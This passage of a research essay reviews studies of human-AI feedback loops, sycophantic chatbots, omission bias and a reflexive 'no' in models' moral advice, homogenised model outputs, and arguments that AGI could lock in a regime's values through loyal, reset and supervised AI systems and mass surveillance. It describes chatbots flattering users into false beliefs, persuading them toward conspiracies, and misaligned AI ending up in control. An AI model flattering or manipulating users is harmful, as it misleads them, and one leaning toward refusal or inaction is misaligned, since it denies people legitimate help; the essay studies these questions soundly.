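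They then used a regression kink design to examine three dates on which the website switched to a new version. This method fits one curve to the data before a date and another to the data after it, and tests whether the slope changes abruptly. Most other influences change gradually, so an abrupt change suggests that something happened at that date. On the main measure, diversity turned significantly downward at all three switches. At the last GPT-3.5 switch, however, four of the six measures showed no significant effect, and the estimate for one of those four was upward.

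A further analysis followed the most active 1 per cent of users and controlled for differences between them, the passage of time, language and other factors. All six estimates of the effect of a new version were negative, but only two were statistically significant, and the result for the main measure was not (p = 0.07). The six estimates come from overlapping data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among six separate studies would be.

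A bend at a version switch could have other causes. A new version may be better at some tasks, refuse different requests or write longer answers, and any of these could change what people type. New versions can also attract different people, although the analysis of individual users partly accounts for this. Two of the three versions have the same January date in their names. If the website adopted both at about the same time, a single outside event could have affected both results. It isn't publicly known whether OpenAI trained the new versions on these conversations. Qiu and colleagues assume only that WildChat users resemble ChatGPT users in general.

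None of these explanations requires the AI to have learned users' beliefs and passed them back. A useful check would be whether diversity also fell after a switch to a version that behaved differently but was trained on no newer human data. If it did, the feedback loop would not be the likely cause.

The measure also counts the subjects people mention, not what they believe. Someone may change their mind about abortion during a month of asking about nothing else, or ask about fifty subjects without changing their mind about any. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and say they are not certain why the drops occurred. They are less careful in their lay summary, which describes "noticeable and sustained drops" after new releases and doesn't mention the rise with GPT-3.5.

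### Experiments with people

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) provides the clearest evidence that people and AI can amplify each other's errors. The researchers showed 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second each and asked whether the faces were more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the sets were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53 per cent of the time. An image-recognition network trained on those 5,000 answers classified sets as "more sad" 65 per cent of the time.

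Noise in the data caused this increase. When the researchers trained the network on accurate labels with a 3-point bias, it reproduced the bias without increasing it. When they trained it on random labels with the same bias, it answered "more sad" every time. If labels contain no other information, always giving the more common answer is the best way to predict them. An AI that learns from people's inconsistent judgements can therefore turn a slight bias in those judgements into a much larger one.

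A new group of 50 people then did the task with the network's help. They gave their own answer, saw the network's, and could change their mind. Over 300 trials, the answers they gave before seeing the network's became more biased. Other groups saw answers from people instead, or received false information about who had given the answers.

| Source of the answers | What participants were told | "More sad" answers, first block | Last block |
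|---|---|---|---|
| AI | An AI | 50.7% | 61.4% |
| AI | Another person | 50.5% | 55.3% |
| People | An AI | 49.0% | 54.6% |
| People | Another person | No significant change | No significant change |

The AI's stronger bias and participants' belief that an AI was answering both had an effect. Participants who disagreed with the AI changed their answer 33 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for those who disagreed with a person and knew it was a person.

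In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of a group of dots was moving to the right. After 30 trials with an algorithm that overestimated by about 25 points, people's own estimates were about 2.7 points too high, compared with 0.6 before. An accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. The two algorithms had equally strong effects, but people thought the accurate one had influenced them more. The same process can make people more accurate or less accurate, and they are poor at noticing which is happening.

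Glickman and Sharot also tested a widely used image generator, Stable Diffusion. When they asked for pictures of financial managers, 85 per cent of the results showed White men. A group of 100 participants picked a White man as the likely financial manager in 32 per cent of trials before seeing these pictures and 38 per cent afterwards. A control group that saw abstract patterns showed no significant change.

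These experiments complete only one turn of the loop, because the researchers did not retrain the network on responses from the people it had influenced. The results therefore don't show whether the bias would keep growing or level off, or how long the effect lasts. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes an earlier study by Vicente and Matute in which people went on copying a biased AI's errors after it had stopped helping them. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* confirmed the amplification of human bias in several samples of English-speaking adults, using stereotypes about White men and women and simulated AI output.

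Experiments show that chatbots can influence people's views in several directions. In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six leading models, either about policy proposals or, in a control group, about travel. About 44 per cent of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. Their opinions tended to move in the same direction as in earlier deliberative polls, where citizens discuss an issue with each other and with experts.

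The spread of opinions rose slightly, by about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 10, although the difference from the control group was not significant. It should have fallen if chatbots were drawing everyone towards one view, so this is evidence against rapid convergence. But the conversations lasted only ten minutes on average, and none of the models learned from them.

A chatbot's effect on false beliefs also depends on its instructions. The conspiracy experiments in the last section used a chatbot to weaken such beliefs. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) tested 3,996 Americans with chatbots instructed to argue for or against a conspiracy theory, and found that chatbots could also strengthen these beliefs.

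### What can break the loop?

Fact-checking may not be enough to prevent false beliefs if an AI chooses which facts to mention. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated a perfectly logical user who is unsure whether a claim is true. In each round, the user states an opinion and the chatbot replies with one of two facts, each of which has a 60 per cent chance of supporting the truth. A flattering chatbot chooses the fact that supports what the user just said.

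Even if the chatbot never lies, it can show a user who voices the false opinion a supporting fact 64 per cent of the time (1 − 0.6²), compared with 40 per cent if it chose at random. The user treats these facts as a fair sample, grows more confident and voices the false opinion more often. When the chatbot always flattered and could invent facts, about half of the simulated users became at least 99 per cent sure of something false. Limiting the chatbot to true facts or warning users about flattery made this rarer but did not prevent it. This loop can occur within a single conversation, without any retraining.

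*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) argues that an AI can make people more confident in a false belief by giving them examples that fit it. If someone wrongly guesses that the rule behind 2, 4, 6 is "add two", an AI that offers 8, 10, 12 increases their confidence without bringing them closer to the real rule, which might be "any rising numbers". In two experiments with 1,604 participants, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that an AI that endorsed people's behaviour changed how they saw a conflict and what they intended to do about it.

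Evidence from outside the loop helps only if people give it enough weight. In Qiu and colleagues' equations, everyone keeps taking accurate measurements, but above the threshold, the beliefs echoed between people and the AI outweigh them. Lower trust would help, and so would subtracting one's own contribution from the AI's answer, but more facts would not. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that warnings reduce the bias people pick up from an AI. This fits Chandra and colleagues' result that being informed reduces users' risk but does not eliminate it.

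Qiu and colleagues also point to abilities that models do not learn from their users, and cite DeepSeek R1 as an example. A model can get better at mathematics by practising on problems with checkable answers, whatever its users believe. Glickman and Sharot's results with an accurate algorithm suggest that people would benefit from this. *Martingale Score* (2025) measured how far language models' reasoning reinforces the opinion they start with. R1 did this much less than the other models tested, which were all about equally prone to it, and debate between models also reduced this tendency. However, the result from one model is not enough to show that its training made the difference.

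Outside checks work best for factual questions. No measurement can settle whether a punishment is just, so an AI that repeats its users' moral views is less likely to encounter evidence that contradicts them. Correction has to come mainly from argument and from the people a practice harms. If those people rarely appear in the training data, or the AI gives their views little weight, the feedback between the AI and its users will mostly repeat everyone else's opinions.

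## Do today's language models narrow ideas or favour inaction?

Many do both, by amounts that vary widely between models and between tests. Nobody has yet measured whether this slows changes in people's values.

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, warned of "value-lock" before ChatGPT was released. A language model learns from a fixed collection of text, so it can keep reproducing the attitudes in that text after society's attitudes have changed, and retraining a large model often enough to keep up was expensive. The main concern in 2021 was the training text. Developers now also routinely train models on human feedback, and some of the evidence below suggests that this later step causes part of the problem.

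### Omission bias in moral advice

Psychologists have long known that people tend to judge harm caused by acting more harshly than equal harm caused by doing nothing, a tendency called omission bias. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared people with four models: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. In the first of four studies, the models and 285 Americans answered 13 moral dilemmas and 9 problems that set a person's own interest against the good of a group.

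One question was about a job someone hates but which helps many people. The researchers could ask "Do you quit?" or "Do you stay?", and in other problems they changed whether helping required action. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people chose the altruistic option about half the time in either case. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25 per cent of the time when it meant carrying on as before.

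The models also tended to answer "no" whatever the question. When the researchers asked about a behaviour and then about its opposite, people's answers differed by 4.6 percentage points on average, while the gap for the four models ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points. Both biases also appeared in a second study, with reworded dilemmas and 474 new participants, and in a third, based on everyday quarrels from a Reddit forum.

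In the fourth study, Cheung and colleagues looked for the cause by comparing three versions of Llama 3.1: the original model trained only to predict text, the chatbot Meta made from it, and Centaur, a version trained on data from psychology experiments. Only the chatbot showed strong omission and yes–no biases. As Maier explains in Dolan's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (2025), this means the biases came from training the model to behave as the company and its users thought a good chatbot should. The evidence comes from one family of models, but it suggests that people who rate answers can pass on a preference for caution that the training text alone does not produce.

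*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test that includes some newer models. It uses 218 pairs of scenarios in which the same two outcomes are possible but the default is reversed. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer, which lies suffering on the road. In the first version, a friend will put the deer down if the driver asks. In the second, the friend will do so unless the driver objects. The model is asked whether the driver should speak up. A model that answers "no" both times lets the deer live in one case and die in the other, so it is following the default rather than a view about the deer. A model that answers "yes" both times has the opposite bias, towards intervening.

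| Model | Inaction both times | Action both times | Same outcome both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 52.8% |
| GLM-4.6 | 25.2% | 2.3% | 72.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.5% | 81.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 73.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0% | 4.6% | 84.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |
| GPT-4o | 6.0% | 8.7% | 85.3% |

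The first two columns are best read together, because a model that was merely careless would be inconsistent in both directions equally often. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is inconsistent in fewer than one in five cases, but nearly always towards inaction. GPT-4o, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash lean slightly or clearly towards action. In the three families where Lee and colleagues tested two sizes, the larger model less often chose inaction both times, with the rate for Llama falling from 49 to 11 per cent.

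GPT-4o was also one of the four models in the earlier study, but it shows no lean towards inaction here, so the result depends heavily on the questions. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" affected models' moral judgements. In the deer test, inaction is always the answer "no", so the results could reflect either a preference for inaction or the habit of saying no that Cheung and colleagues found. Lee and colleagues also selected scenarios likely to provoke the bias. On a random sample of all their valid scenarios, the average rate for the eight models in their main test was about 17 per cent, compared with 30 per cent on the selected ones.

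In their main test, the researchers forbade the models to reason before answering. When they let the same eight models think step by step, the average rate of double inaction fell from 30 to 14 per cent, while double action rose from 6 to 14. On average the lean towards inaction disappeared, although many answers were still inconsistent. But asking a model for a first answer and then for the best case against it raised double inaction to 40 per cent, perhaps because the first answer was often "no" and the model then defended it.

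Omission bias favours whatever is already under way, much like the stepwise baseline for side effects described earlier. A biased adviser will recommend letting a reform proceed if the government has scheduled it, but leaving things alone if nobody has. Most possible reforms are unscheduled, so the bias would usually protect existing arrangements. But Maier stresses that the research covers only the advice, and that its influence on the people who receive it is an open question.

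### Do different models give the same answers?

Homogenisation is a loss of variety in ideas, wording or values across people or models. The best-known evidence of it in language models comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). The researchers collected 26,000 real user requests that have many good answers, such as writing a motto or a metaphor. They gave 100 of these to more than 70 models, 50 times each.

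A program compared the answers by turning each text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings got similar lists. Identical texts score 1 and unrelated ones score close to 0. In 79 per cent of cases, the average similarity among one model's 50 answers to a request was above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages of 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba wrote exactly the same motto for a self-help page: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

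These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how similar good answers to the same request ought to be. Jiang and colleagues report that randomly paired answers score 0.1 to 0.2, but those pairs mostly answer different requests, and they call the figure a guide to the scale, not a matched baseline. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) made a stricter comparison, using pairs of the original answers that respond to the same request with different ideas, such as a metaphor of time as a river and one of time as a thief. These pairs score about 0.7, and 20 to 32 per cent of them exceed 0.8. Among all pairs of answers to the same request, 61 per cent exceed 0.8, even with a sampling method intended to increase variety. A real effect remains, but much of the similarity comes from answering the same question in the same style.

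The answers themselves are more revealing than the similarity scores. Of 2,150 answers from 43 of the original models to the request for a metaphor about time, 90 per cent compared time to a river, and the rest used many rarer images. But time was one of the least varied of twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, so answers on other subjects should vary more.

Neither study compared the models with people. The river has been a common image for time since the ancient Greeks, and people asked for a metaphor might choose it nearly as often as the models did. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to check this by paying people online to write answers, but abandoned the attempt because they suspected AI had written most of them.

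An experiment with human writers avoids this problem. In *Generative AI Enhances Individual Creativity but Reduces the Collective Diversity of Novel Content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked about 300 people to write very short stories. Some worked alone, while others could see either one idea from GPT-4 or up to five. Readers judged the stories written with AI ideas to be more creative, and the least creative writers improved most. But those stories were also more alike than the unaided ones. Each writer therefore had a reason to accept the help, even though it reduced variety across the group. The experiment shows that models can make people's work more similar, at least within a single task. Evidence from everyday use is weaker, since the WildChat results were mixed.

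### Why training favours the typical answer

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) traces part of the problem to the people who rate answers. Psychologists have found that people like what is familiar and easy to process. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in a public set of ratings. When answers were equally correct, raters tended to give higher marks to those that a language model assigned a higher probability.

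Training can turn this slight preference into a large one. Let α be the strength of the raters' preference for typical text, and β the strength of the penalty that developers apply when the trained model departs from the original one. For answers of equal quality, the model after training gives each a probability proportional to

(original probability)^(1 + α/β)

Suppose the original model compares time to a river 60 per cent of the time and to a thief 40 per cent of the time, and the two metaphors are equally good. With no preference for typical text, the shares stay the same. If α equals β, the exponent is 2 and the river's share rises to 69 per cent. If α is five times β, the exponent is 6 and the share rises to 92 per cent. This can happen even if raters don't dislike the thief and find the river only slightly more familiar.

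Raters also disagree, and training can hide this. Jiang and colleagues collected 31,250 judgements of answers, with 25 people judging each item. The programs that score answers during training matched people's ratings less well on items where tastes differed, even when the answers were of similar overall quality. A program that predicts one score for everybody cannot reward an answer for appealing strongly to a third of people.

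On this account the rarer answers are still in the model, and a different request can bring them out. Zhang and colleagues asked models for several answers at once, with a probability for each, and measured 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety in creative writing. Schaeffer and colleagues tested five rewordings of a plain request on 15 models. The most effective one described the model as a poet known for startling images. It made the answers much more varied by the numerical measures and cut the most common idea from 48 to about 35 per cent of the answers that could be classified. But the number of distinct ideas, counting rare ideas for less than common ones, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance.

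Most people type a plain request and take the first answer, so a model's default answers matter more than what an expert can get from it. Companies could change these defaults by rewording requests behind the scenes, as Schaeffer and colleagues suggest. Jiang and colleagues see such methods as part of the solution but also want changes to training, so that variety does not depend on users.

### AI and the breadth of science

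Science is a useful place to look for narrowing because databases record what researchers publish. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, analysed 41.3 million papers published in six natural sciences between 1980 and 2025 and identified about 311,000 that used AI. Scientists who used AI published three times as many papers as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations. But batches of papers that used AI covered a 4.63 per cent smaller range of topics than equally large batches that did not. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22 per cent less likely to cite one another, so more people were working on a popular topic without building on each other's results.

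The most likely reason is that AI methods need a lot of data, so the scientists who use them concentrate on topics where data is plentiful. They do less work on the origins of natural phenomena, which have left few traces to measure.

Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause and effect. The difference is small, and part of it might arise because papers that use AI share a vocabulary of methods. Most of the evidence concerns older techniques such as image recognition, since language models came into wide use only at the end of the period. AI papers made up less than 1 per cent of the total, so their narrower range is weak evidence that science as a whole has narrowed.

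Bekkerman, Li and colleagues addressed that larger question in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026), using the full text of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. The variety of topics in physics and mathematics stayed flat after ChatGPT appeared. In computer science, it kept falling at nearly the same rate as it had for years. In biology and medicine, it seemed to drop sharply after 2022, but most of the drop disappeared when the researchers removed 105 standard phrases about matters such as licences and authors' contributions. Language models had changed the use of about a thousand words, mostly in ways that affected style.

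Other studies examine language models more directly and reach different conclusions. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) examined 2.1 million preprints and found that scientists who write with these models cite more varied sources, including books and newer, less-cited work. *The Rise of Large Language Models* (2026), a study of US grant proposals, suggests that AI's early effect may be less to speed up research than to change how applicants phrase their ideas and fit them to prevailing norms.

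The effect may be stronger when AI proposes the research itself. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, had five AI systems, each run with five language models, produce 219,655 research ideas from small sets of published papers. They instructed the systems to be novel, using one prompt that called for ideas "unlike anything seen before", but the range of ideas was 7.5 per cent narrower than that of human papers in the same areas. The ideas were also closer to their source papers than later human work was, and they included 28.5 per cent of the next year's most common topics, compared with 36.5 per cent for human papers that built on the same sources. Four of the five models were small, but GPT-5.4, the largest, produced the narrowest range of ideas. Some of the difference may be due to style, as with the metaphors, because a few models wrote all the AI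 ideas and thousands of people wrote the papers.

These findings bear on the argument, mentioned at the start, that AI deepens existing scientific frameworks by making them more productive. *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* also gives reasons why AI might help science escape them. An AI's training text includes abandoned alternatives, such as the geometric algebra that William Clifford devised in 1878, which lost out to a simpler rival. The AI could match these alternatives with current problems, and it has no career to protect or years of training to abandon. The evidence about raters weakens this second point, because if a model's raters favoured familiar answers, it may have acquired their preference.

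The strongest evidence that models don't always narrow ideas comes from mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the result, which also settles two other central conjectures. In December an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing spaces that can be matched to the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* reports that the main result is proved in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Experts had failed to solve these problems for decades, so models clearly can go beyond the typical answer.

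The studies of narrowing provide little evidence about mathematics. Hao and colleagues left it out, and it was the only one of the twelve fields Tang and Yang studied in which AI ideas were not more concentrated than human papers. Mathematics is also unusual because a computer can check a proof. A valid argument will pass the check however strange it looks to a rater, so training and search can reward it.

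People had posed all the questions that the proofs answer, and the proofs use the established language of the field, so they don't refute the argument about frameworks. Hao and colleagues likewise suspect that AI is better at solving known problems than at finding new ones. But AI could either entrench existing frameworks or help researchers leave them. If AI quickly answers the questions that a framework can handle, researchers have less reason to keep using that framework.

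### Conversations that loosen beliefs

AI can also shift beliefs that people have held for years. In the experiments mentioned earlier, from *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs Through Dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), more than 2,000 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then answered that evidence in a three-round conversation. Afterwards, about a quarter of the participants no longer leaned towards believing the theory, and the drop in belief lasted at least two months. A control group that talked to the AI about something else showed no comparable change.

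This is good evidence that contact with AI need not harden existing beliefs. The evidence people have for their beliefs is often specific and obscure, and a model trained on text about it can respond in detail where a friend could not. But the researchers had instructed the model to persuade. Training an ordinary assistant partly on its users' approval gives it less incentive to challenge them.

The result is also compatible with homogenisation, because the conversations moved people from unusual beliefs towards the accepted account. The reduced variety was an improvement in these cases because the accepted account was right. But if the model took the majority's view as its standard, the same skill would also work against a minority that was right, such as the early opponents of slavery.

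### Does replacing the models solve the problem?

The most obvious objection to the fear of value-lock is that companies now replace their leading models every few months. Bender and colleagues worried about models too expensive to retrain, but if a model is used for less than a year, its own biases have little time to hold anyone back.

Some habits disappear quickly. Bekkerman and colleagues found that "delve", which ChatGPT was notorious for overusing, was rare in scientific papers before 2023, peaked in 2024 and fell sharply in 2025. They attribute the fall to newer models and to growing public awareness of AI-written text. Developers and users can get rid of a habit within about a year once people notice it and find it embarrassing.

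Similarity between answers has lasted longer. Schaeffer and colleagues tested 15 models more recent than those in the original study. The average similarity between answers from the same model was 0.805, in line with the earlier result. Omission bias has not simply faded with time either. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-4.6 are newer than GPT-4o but showed more of it in the deer test.

A new model has much in common with its predecessor. It learns from largely the same text, including a growing amount written by earlier models. Its developers use similar methods, so each round of training reintroduces any preference for typical answers. They may also reuse the constitution they wrote for earlier models, which they revise but seldom rewrite from scratch. Jiang and colleagues suggest that shared data and text generated by other models could explain why competing companies' models sound alike, but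 they cannot test this because the companies keep the details of training secret.

The reply shows that a bias can outlast a model, but not that values do. A successor's training text also includes recent writing, and raters judge its answers by current standards. To see which influence is stronger, researchers could put the same moral questions to every version of a model over several years and compare the answers with opinion polls from the same dates. If public opinion moved and the models lagged further behind with each release, that would be value-lock in the original sense.

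### From narrow answers to fixed values

How much people's values vary is a separate question from how fast those values change. A population can hold very similar values and still change them quickly, as when a fashion spreads through a country. If most people took advice from a few models, a single update could shift the views of millions at once, which would reduce variety but be the opposite of stagnation. A society can also stay deeply divided for centuries, with neither side changing its mind. Counting how many metaphors a model offers therefore doesn't directly measure how fast moral views change.

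Narrower AI answers could still slow moral change, because new moral views usually begin with a minority, and a society that hears fewer unusual ideas has fewer to adopt. For this to happen, people would have to encounter fewer minority views because of AI, and their values would then have to change more slowly over years. The writing experiment supports the first step, but only for story ideas within a single task. None of these experiments followed people long enough to test the second step. The longest follow-up was two months, and it measured factual beliefs that an AI had tried to change.

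Researchers still lack a comparison of how the values of heavy AI users and otherwise similar people change over several years. This would be difficult to run because people choose how much to use AI, and non-users are becoming harder to find as assistants become part of ordinary software. Researchers could instead assign volunteers to assistants that differ only in how readily they offer unfamiliar views, then ask the volunteers the same moral questions every few months. If those whose assistants offered unfamiliar views less readily kept their old answers for longer, that would be the first direct evidence that an assistant's narrowness slows changes in its users' values.

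## Could AI keep a government or a set of values in place indefinitely?

The narrowing described so far is a by-product of how companies train their models, and the companies could reduce it if they wanted to. A government determined to keep its doctrine in force would want to prevent such corrections. *AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, argues that AGI would let an institution preserve its doctrine for at least millions of years and plausibly for trillions. The paper mostly claims that this is technically feasible and says little about how likely it is.

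Earlier attempts to make a regime permanent failed, including Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich", which lasted twelve years. Regimes have fallen because foreigners invaded, leaders died, new technologies favoured other values, or soldiers and officials changed sides. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI could remove each of these causes. In their account, an institution would store its values without loss, build AI systems that carry them out, check those systems for drift, and become so dominant that nobody could interfere.

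### Storing values without loss

Writing preserves values poorly. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a technology they never imagined, and the text records too little of their thinking to show how they would have judged it. An AGI could question an institution's founders about thousands of borderline cases and later answer on their behalf. If scientists learn to copy a human brain into a computer, the institution could keep the founders' minds. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to explain the US Constitution.

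A stored mind is a digital file, and hardware faults gradually corrupt files. The simplest protection is to keep several copies, compare them regularly, and overwrite any copy that disagrees with the majority. Suppose each copy of a bit (a single 0 or 1) has a 1 per cent chance of flipping in a year. With three copies, the majority is wrong only if at least two flip in the same year, which has a probability of

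3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000298

or about 1 in 3,400.

| Copies of the bit | Chance that the majority is wrong in a given year | Chance of an error within a million years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | Almost 100% |
| 3 | 1 in 3,400 | Almost 100% |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | Almost 100% |
| 7 | 1 in 2.9 million | 29% |
| 9 | 1 in 82 million | 1.2% |
| 11 | 1 in 2.3 billion | 0.04% |

Each extra pair of copies makes an error nearly thirty times less likely. At the same failure rate, 31 copies could preserve 125 terabytes of data for a million years with less than a 1 per cent chance of a single wrong bit. More efficient error-correcting codes need much less storage. A similar approach can protect calculations, by running each part on several machines and passing on the most common result.

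These figures hold only if the copies fail independently. A meteor that hits a computer damages every bit in it, so the copies have to be far apart. But distance does not protect against a faulty update sent to every site. If there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an event that changes all the copies in the same way, the record has a 90 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years, a 37 per cent chance of lasting 10,000, and almost no chance of lasting a million, however many copies there are. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate act could cause such an event, so the rest of their argument is about preventing both.

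### Keeping AI systems loyal

Past rulers depended on soldiers, officials and engineers who had wishes of their own. AI systems could do these jobs instead, but only if someone can align them, and nobody yet knows how to do this reliably for very capable AI. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that a dominant institution would face an easier version of the problem. It could manage with AI of roughly human ability, and without competitors it could use slow and expensive methods. It could also accept an imperfect match with its founders' values, since one imperfect handover to AI may preserve those values better than hundreds of handovers between human generations. If alignment fails altogether, they expect misaligned AI to end up in control.

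An AI system that starts out loyal may still undergo value drift, an unintended change in its goals. It has to keep learning in order to be useful, and new experience could change its values if they are spread across many habits and intuitions, as human values seem to be. Error correction cannot prevent this, because it only repairs corrupted data, and learning may change the system's values without corrupting any.

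The institution could therefore reset its AI systems often. For an important decision, it could start a fresh copy of the original system and give that copy only the information it needs. Where systems need long experience, copies with less experience could supervise them, retesting them in simulated crises and inspecting their internal workings. The institution could also ask many copies the same question, vary the order of the evidence, and follow the majority.

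The economist Hanson (2022) had already objected to the version of this argument in MacAskill's book. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he points out that an immortal entity need not have stable values. Firms, clubs, cities and nations can in principle live forever, yet their values often change a great deal. Software is immortal too, but people keep changing it, and it "rots". Hanson also doubts that an AGI would keep its values in a separate module that learning doesn't change.

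Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose resets partly in case there is no separate module. Firms and nations differ from the institution they imagine because firms and nations constantly replace their members and can't restore their founders to their original condition. Software is a closer comparison. An old program usually stops working because the systems around it have changed, even though its code is intact. A reset could likewise restore an AI judge's values but not the world in which they made sense. After 10,000 years of change, the judge would need a long explanation before it could decide anything, and that explanation might change its views.

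Majority voting only helps with random drift. If an argument persuades one copy to abandon the founders' values, it will probably persuade the others too, because they share the same design. In the simulations by Fadel and colleagues described earlier, agents built on the same language model grew more alike even when each saw only its own replies. To detect systematic drift, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest giving a less informed copy an accurate summary of what the experienced copy now wants. If the less informed copy is confident that the experienced one has broken a rule it never wanted broken, the institution treats the change as drift.

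This test doesn't distinguish corruption from moral learning. Madison owned slaves, and the constitution he helped to write protected slavery. If a restored Madison had been shown a summary of modern views on racial equality, he might well have reported a fault. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman acknowledge that these methods would block changes that come from reflection as well as accidental ones. They also warn that resetting and testing minds in this way could be seriously wrong if AI systems have moral standing.

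### Halting philosophy and technology

Some arguments might unsettle every copy of an AI system. A sufficiently conservative institution could avoid answering them by choosing a mediocre but safe option, then training simple AI systems to recognise the troublesome arguments and keep them away from the other systems. It could also stop philosophical inquiry altogether. These measures could preserve a set of values that would not withstand scrutiny.

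The institution could go further and halt technological and social change, so that it never had to apply its values to a new situation. Its AI systems would then have little to learn, which would remove the main cause of drift. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, described earlier, also avoids anything unprecedented, but it does so because of a rule for avoiding catastrophe, whereas the institution would choose stagnation to preserve its values.

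Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are especially confident that a civilisation could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could do so while completely stagnant. Over longer periods, stagnation endangers the institution, because complex life on Earth is likely to die out in one to two billion years as the Sun changes, and an institution that had stopped technological progress too early could not leave the planet.

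They also allow that all institutions that keep doing philosophy might eventually reach similar conclusions, for example because some moral claims are true. In that case, only institutions that refused to investigate certain questions could hold on to very different values, and a ban on inquiry would then be the main way to lock in a mistake. An institution that gave up new ideas and technologies could fall behind its rivals, so a ban would be safe only if it had no serious rivals or could defend itself against them.

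### Holding off everyone else

The last part of the argument concerns an institution with uncontested military and economic power. Natural disasters would be a minor threat to it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite Toby Ord's estimate that such disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of destroying humanity or permanently ending civilisation. AI systems powered by nuclear energy could also keep running through years of darkened skies.

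AI could watch human opponents constantly. In 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent eight specialised chips that together probably had at least as much computing power as a human brain. At that price, using eight chips to watch each of eight billion people would have cost about $700 trillion a year, around seven times the world's economic output. But the price of computing has historically fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. Even at the slowest rate, the annual cost would fall below $20 trillion after two decades. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman doubt that so much surveillance would be necessary. The institution might only have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power, or settling in space without permission.

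Philosopher Eric Schliesser (2022) argues in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* that the argument skips too quickly over how an institution would become so dominant. He notes that it begins by supposing that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up the institution. In his view, this amounts to assuming something close to world peace, just as climate change puts the great powers under strain.

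MacAskill expects AI to speed up its own development so much that a country with a small lead could soon be far ahead of all the others, and could then dominate them without any agreement. He also argues that lock-in doesn't require a single world power. Two countries could design their military AI to obey a treaty permanently, and a country that was easy to defend could lock in its values at home. These replies make the argument less dependent on world peace, but they rely on forecasts about technology. Schliesser's doubt remains reasonable as long as several powers are closely matched.

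Schliesser also rejects the view of history in MacAskill's book, which compares society to molten glass that can take many shapes now but will eventually set. The book gives the example of China, where many schools of philosophy competed before the culture became more rigid. Schliesser replies that MacAskill offers no measure of how malleable a society is, and that the book itself describes the modern world as culturally uniform. He points out that the competing schools flourished during the Warring States period, when China had no single ruler. He argues that political division helped keep ideas varied, and that technology need not make them uniform, since writing, for instance, greatly increased the number of ideas in circulation.

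Without a measure of how open values are to change, nobody can show that they are unusually open today. MacAskill's later argument depends less on this claim. He argues that death, conquest and invention have driven past change, and that new technology could remove these causes. Unlike a written law, which needs people to enforce it, an AI system could enforce the law itself. But Schliesser's emphasis on political division fits the rest of the argument well. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman call their arguments about storage and defence solid and are less sure about alignment and drift, yet their case for defence starts from an institution that is already dominant.

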